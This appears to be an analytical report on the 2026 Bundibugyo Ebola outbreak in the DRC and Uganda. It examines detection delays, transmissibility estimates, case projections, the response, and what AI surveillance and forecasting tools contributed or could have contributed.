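The DRC averaged about 600 new cases a week from mid-July to late August, 490 a week from then to mid-November, and 440 a week after that. The outbreak has stopped accelerating but shows little sign of ending.

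Uganda did much better. It had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, announced on 28 July that it had interrupted local transmission, and then completed the required monitoring period, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from ESCMID, Europe's society for infectious-disease specialists. Kenya and Nigeria reported imported cases in the autumn.

Sources give different dates for "the declaration" because three bodies each made one. The DRC's health ministry declared an outbreak on 15 May, WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May, and Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, declared a continental emergency on 18 May. WHO's first two bulletins date its declaration to 16 May, but its formal statement, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), is from 17 May. WHO repeated the 17 May date on 22 May in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency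 Committee* (2026).

### Detection

The known events before the declaration were:

- **24 April:** A health worker, the first known patient, develops symptoms.
- **30 April:** A laboratory in Bunia, Ituri's capital, tests the first samples for Ebola. The results are negative.
- **5 May:** People on social media report unexplained deaths in Mongbwalu, a mining area. WHO receives an alert that four health workers there have died within four days.
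- **8 May:** The province receives an official alert.
- **12–13 May:** Investigators visit the affected areas.
- **14 May:** The national laboratory in Kinshasa, INRB, tests 13 samples and finds an Ebola-type virus in eight.
- **15 May:** Sequencing identifies Bundibugyo virus. The DRC declares an outbreak, and Uganda confirms its first case.

Akem and Oben count 20 days from the first known symptoms to the first positive test. WHO described a "four-week detection gap", but the dates it gave are less than three weeks apart.

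The most avoidable delay came from the Ebola test at Bunia's laboratory, which ran on GeneXpert, an automated PCR machine. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains that the test detects only the Zaire type. That type had caused most previous outbreaks. Michigan Public (2026) reported that officials had begun to worry about Ebola in mid-April, and attributed the 30 April date to INRB's director, Jean-Jacques Muyembe. More samples tested negative in May before officials sent some to Kinshasa.

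WHO attributed the gap to health workers not suspecting Ebola, partly because other diseases with similar symptoms were circulating. That may explain the first cases. But if Muyembe's date is right, somebody suspected Ebola and tested for it two weeks before INRB found the virus, so during those two weeks the test was a bigger problem than health workers not suspecting Ebola.

The virus had almost certainly been spreading before 24 April. According to *Charting Ebola Responses* (Think Global Health, 2026), the Red Cross said that three of its workers who died had probably been exposed in late March. CDC simulated outbreaks that would have caused the reported deaths to estimate when an animal first infected a person. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) gives a median date of 19 February if 50 people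 had died by 24 May, or 29 January if 200 had. The full delay would then be 12 to 15 weeks.

**AI in detection.** BEACON, an event-based surveillance programme at Boston University that uses AI, had reported four similar clusters of illness before the outbreak was known. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, list them:

| Date | Place | What happened |
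|---|---|---|
| 9 March | North Kivu, DRC | One suspected Ebola case; no test result published |
| 10 March | Kasaï, DRC | One death and several people with similar symptoms; reported negative for Ebola |
| 30 March | Burundi, near the DRC border | 35 cases and five deaths; negative for more than 200 pathogens |
| 22 April | South Sudan | Three suspected cases; negative for Ebola and three other viruses |

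Bhadelia and colleagues don't claim that any of these signals belonged to the Bundibugyo outbreak, and Kasaï is far from Ituri. They point out that the region often has undiagnosed clusters. BEACON had noticed the signals, but no public report explained their cause. Faster reading would have added little unless someone had also followed up the negative tests.

On 20 April, the prototype of a second AI tool, LOVS, forecast at least one new outbreak of a filovirus (the family that includes Ebola) in sub-Saharan Africa within six months. One person built the system with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Apolitical's *LOVS*, which reads like the developer's own account, counts the forecast as a success. The forecast was correct, but it named neither Ituri nor Bundibugyo. Another outbreak somewhere in the region was already fairly likely, since the DRC had declared an Ebola outbreak the previous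 September and Ethiopia had an outbreak of the related Marburg virus in 2025.

No published account credits GPT-Rosalind with any part in detecting the outbreak. Government partners got access to the model only after INRB identified the virus. The model's strength in genomics would probably not have saved much time, since INRB and its partners identified the species within a day of the first positive test.

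### Spread

At the start of the outbreak, nobody knew how contagious the virus was. In June, the EU's disease-control agency, ECDC, compared several estimates of R, the average number of people each case infects, in its review *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026). *Estimated Transmissibility and Case Fatality Rate of Bundibugyo Virus, Uganda, 2007* (De Padua and Akhmetzhanov, 2026) added another estimate in October.

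The last column of the table shows 1 − 1/R, the minimum share of patients that a country would have to isolate to bring R down to 1. The calculation assumes that isolated patients infect nobody, so the real share would be higher.

| Estimate | R | Based on | Patients to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Padua and Akhmetzhanov | 1.55 | The 2007 outbreak, before control measures | 35% |
| Earlier study cited by ECDC | 1.37 | The 2012 outbreak | 27% |
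| CDC | About 2.5 | Published estimates from past Ebola outbreaks | 60% |
| Epiforecasts, a modelling group | 1.29–3.06 | Cases and deaths in the DRC and Uganda up to 13 June 2026 | 22–67% |

Only one estimate in the table was based on the new outbreak, and its range was so wide that planners could not tell from it whether they had to isolate a quarter of patients or two-thirds. CDC's figure was an assumption taken from earlier outbreaks (*Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak* (2026)).

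There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of R for the autumn, but the case counts allow a rough one. Xinhua's *WHO warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains concerning* (2026) reports 1,472 cases in the three weeks to 7 November and 1,388 in the three weeks before, a rise of 6%. With a generation interval of about 15 days, R would be about 1.04. This national figure combines a fall in cases in Ituri with a 31% rise in neighbouring North Kivu, where the same calculation gives an R of about 1.2.

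*Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, 2026) used two simple methods to estimate the total number of cases by 27 May, when the DRC had confirmed 125.

The first method estimates cases from deaths. The DRC had reported 240 suspected or confirmed deaths. If 30% of these were from Ebola, there were 72 Ebola deaths, and if a third of patients die, that means about 218 cases. But deaths occur about 11 days after symptoms begin, and cases doubled every 10 days in the main scenario, so the outbreak had roughly doubled by the time those people died, to about 450 cases.

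The second method estimates the number of cases in Ituri from the three that Uganda had found among people arriving from the DRC. Given how many people normally make that journey, three cases in Uganda suggested about 945 in Ituri, with an uncertainty range of 196 to 2,274. At least two of the three people had reportedly travelled for medical care, so sick people may have been more likely than others to cross the border, which would make this estimate too high.

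McCabe and colleagues estimated a total of between about 280 and 2,520 cases, depending on their assumptions. Even the lowest estimate was more than twice the confirmed count.

In June, CDC projected case numbers for 22 August under different assumptions about the share of patients isolated from 24 May onward. Assuming 50 deaths by 24 May, it estimated a 65% chance of at least 20,000 cases if 20% of patients were isolated. If 70% were isolated, that chance fell to 1%, and there was a 94% chance of fewer than 10,000 cases.

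The DRC had 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths on 22 August. That is far below 20,000, but it doesn't show that CDC was wrong, because the 65% applied only if the response was poor. Nobody seems to have published the share of patients who were actually isolated, so it's unclear which scenario to compare with the outcome. ECDC warned that CDC's R was relatively high and that its model left out people's efforts to avoid infection, both of which could make the projections too large.

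The deaths look less reassuring than the cases. In the 70% scenario, CDC gave a 90% chance of fewer than 2,000 deaths, but there were 2,642. If the virus killed a third of patients, as CDC assumed, that many deaths would mean about 8,000 cases. So either the virus was deadlier this time or the DRC was missing many of the milder cases.

Mwenebitu and colleagues used the DRC's published totals up to 14 July to project cases six months ahead. Two of their methods fitted curves that level off, and a third assumed cases would keep rising by the recent average of 47.6 a day.

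| Method | Projection for 14 January 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 2,435 | 2,423 cases by 19 July |
| Gompertz curve | 3,508 | 5,514 cases by 22 August |
| Straight line | 10,839 | 11,114 cases by 10 November |

In five days, the outbreak almost reached the size that the first projection had given for six months later. The Gompertz curve had fitted the past data best, but its projection was far too low. When the researchers removed one constraint from a similar curve, its projected final total rose from about 3,500 to more than 24,000, so the data were of little use for predicting how the outbreak would end.

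Mwenebitu and colleagues reported that the Gompertz method had predicted too few cases each time they tested it on earlier dates, and they warned against treating its projections as upper limits. They also explained that a national total can hide the fact that an outbreak is slowing in one place and growing in another. In July, 90% of cases were in Ituri, but North Kivu later accounted for a much larger share of the epidemic.

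**AI in modelling.** All the models above are conventional statistical models. The best-publicised AI forecast came from the Preparedness Data Exchange (PDX), a WHO system that combines health, climate, animal and travel data. The WHO Foundation, which raises money for WHO, reports in *Why AI Will Speed up the Next Ebola Response* (2026) that on 15 May PDX put the chance of spread to Uganda at 80%. The foundation's *Prepare, Predict, Act* adds that the forecast gave Uganda "the chance to get ahead of the outbreak".

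The dates don't support this. Uganda confirmed its first case on 15 May, in a man who had entered hospital on 11 May and died on 14 May, so the virus was in Uganda at least four days before the forecast. The warning may still have helped officials prepare for further cases, but most epidemiologists would have considered Uganda at high risk anyway because it borders Ituri.

LOVS published forecasts with fixed dates, which is good practice. On 22 June it predicted more than 1,965 cases and at least 988 deaths by 19 July. There were 2,423 cases and 967 deaths, so the case forecast was correct and the death forecast was slightly too high. The case forecast would also have been correct with 20,000 cases, so giving probabilities for a full range of outcomes would have allowed a better test.

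Richard Hatchett, CEPI's chief executive, said in June that people were using AI tools to compare the locations of cases with areas of conflict. *How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak* (Akwagyiram, 2026) doesn't name the tools. CEPI had access to GPT-Rosalind by then, but there is no public evidence that anyone used it to model this outbreak.

### Response

Without a vaccine or approved drug, the response depended on finding patients early, isolating them and monitoring everyone they might have infected. WHO recommended most of the main measures in its declaration of 17 May.

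**Isolation and treatment.** WHO advised countries to isolate confirmed patients until two tests at least 48 hours apart were negative, and to set up treatment centres close to the outbreak. Ituri had no standard Ebola treatment centre when the outbreak began, so hospitals improvised.

The shortage of beds may not have been the main limit on care for long. On 27 May, only 11 confirmed patients were in hospital, filling 8.7% of the beds available for them, although 125 people had tested positive and 17 of them had died. Some of the others had probably recovered or received their results late, but it seems that many were never admitted.

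Fear and mistrust were part of the reason. On 21 May people set fire to two treatment tents at Rwampara hospital while six patients were receiving care there. Six months later, WHO reported that 452 of the 720 deaths in the previous three weeks had happened outside treatment centres. Those 452 people could have infected the relatives who cared for them and anyone who handled their bodies.

By 27 May laboratories had a backlog of 126 samples out of 774. That day the Ituri laboratory received 73 samples and analysed three. WHO and its partners then brought in RadiOne machines, which can detect Bundibugyo virus near the patient. The machines greatly reduced testing times, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Decentralized testing speeds Ebola response*. At the end of June the DRC had ten testing sites, but IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 45* still described the number of machines in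 the field as a primary bottleneck.

**Contact tracing.** Health workers are supposed to check each contact daily for 21 days. In its second report on the outbreak, WHO (2026) put the follow-up rate at 21% on 21 May. By the autumn it had risen to 79–84%, still below the 95% target.

In late May, the DRC listed about 21 contacts per confirmed case. At that ratio, with each contact monitored for three weeks, 450 new cases a week would require contact tracers to check about 28,000 people every day. An armed attack in North Kivu on 5 November killed 66 civilians, including three health workers, and interrupted the monitoring of more than 1,000 contacts. By then, WHO had verified 81 attacks on healthcare.

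Uganda listed 436 contacts for its first nine cases, or about 48 per case. Its teams used Go.Data, contact-tracing software that they knew from earlier outbreaks of mpox, cholera and another type of Ebola. The software probably helped, but Uganda also had far fewer cases, and its teams could usually reach the contacts.

**Borders.** WHO advised the DRC and Uganda to screen departing travellers and told other countries not to close their borders, because closures push people onto unmonitored routes. By 27 May the DRC had screened 99% of the travellers counted at its official checkpoints, but that figure excludes people who used informal crossings, including mining routes. Uganda postponed its Martyrs' Day celebrations, which draw large crowds.

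WHO released $3.9 million from its emergency fund within a day of the declaration, less than 1% of the more than $500 million that the response was predicted to need. The WHO Regional Office for Africa requested about $319 million for June to November in a separate plan, the *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Continental Preparedness and Response Plan* (2026). Africa CDC acknowledged in *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026) that late payments to health workers were still causing tension and slowing the response in November.

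LOVS is the best-documented example of AI used in the response. It gathers public reports from health authorities and aid organisations, and users can ask it questions in plain language. Its developer sent recommendations to UNICEF on 12 June, and Apolitical says they matched most of the priorities in the plan UNICEF published at the end of July. Experienced planners could have reached the same conclusions on their own, so the match doesn't show that UNICEF used the recommendations. LOVS also identified places where one organisation's contact tracing did not connect properly with another's patient care, which is easy to miss when each organisation reads only its own reports.

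OpenAI's Codex produced part of LOVS, but Apolitical doesn't mention GPT-Rosalind. No other published account mentions GPT-Rosalind being used in the outbreak response. Health agencies and aid groups may have used it without saying so.

### Which delays could software have shortened?

The answers below are judgements about one outbreak, and nobody can rerun it to check them.

| Delay | Main cause | Could better software have helped? |
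|---|---|---|
| Up to three months before the first known case | Nobody recognised or reported the early cases | Only if someone had recorded the illnesses and deaths |
| 30 April to 14 May, from the first test to the first positive | A test that could not detect this virus | Yes, by prompting a different test |
| 14 to 17 May, from the first positive to the international emergency | Confirmation and consultation | Hardly, since it took three days |
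| Backlog of samples in late May | Too few machines and difficult transport | A little, by choosing which samples to test first |
| Contacts whom nobody checked | Violence, displacement, fear and poor transport | A little, by finding gaps in the lists |
| Late pay for health workers | Africa CDC does not give a cause | Perhaps payroll software, but not a biology model |

A language model could have helped most in the two weeks after the first negative test. Given the results, it could have pointed out that several people seemed to have Ebola, that GeneXpert detects only one type, and that another type had caused an outbreak in the DRC in 2012. It could then have suggested sending samples to Kinshasa at once.

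If that had saved 10 days and cases were doubling every 10 days, the response would have started with an outbreak half the size. CDC's simulations suggest that the size of an outbreak can greatly affect its later growth. With 70% of patients isolated, the chance of at least 10,000 cases by August was 6% if 50 people had died by 24 May, but 42% if 200 had.

This advice would not have required GPT-Rosalind. Any good general model could probably have given it, or it could have been printed on every negative result: "This test does not detect Bundibugyo virus." Someone in Bunia would still have needed to act on it, and INRB would still have needed to receive the samples.

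Software could also have cleaned up the data. The DRC's report for 23 May gave 119 suspected deaths on its cover page, but the figures in its table added up to 220. Laboratories had six positive samples with no patient form, so nobody could tell which health zone they came from. Aru, a health zone with a confirmed case, had no contacts listed. A language model that read each day's report could have flagged these problems within minutes, while staff might still have found the missing information.

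Better data would have helped the modellers more than better models. McCabe and colleagues had to guess what share of the reported deaths were from Ebola, and their estimate depended heavily on that guess. ECDC found that many different combinations of assumptions fitted the available data. A language model could have run more of those combinations, but it could not have determined which one was right.

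Software could have done much less about the longest-lasting problems. Fighting on the road can stop a contact tracer from following a route planned by a model, and a family that distrusts the response may hide a sick child even if a model has translated the message about safe burials. WHO now calls rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response.
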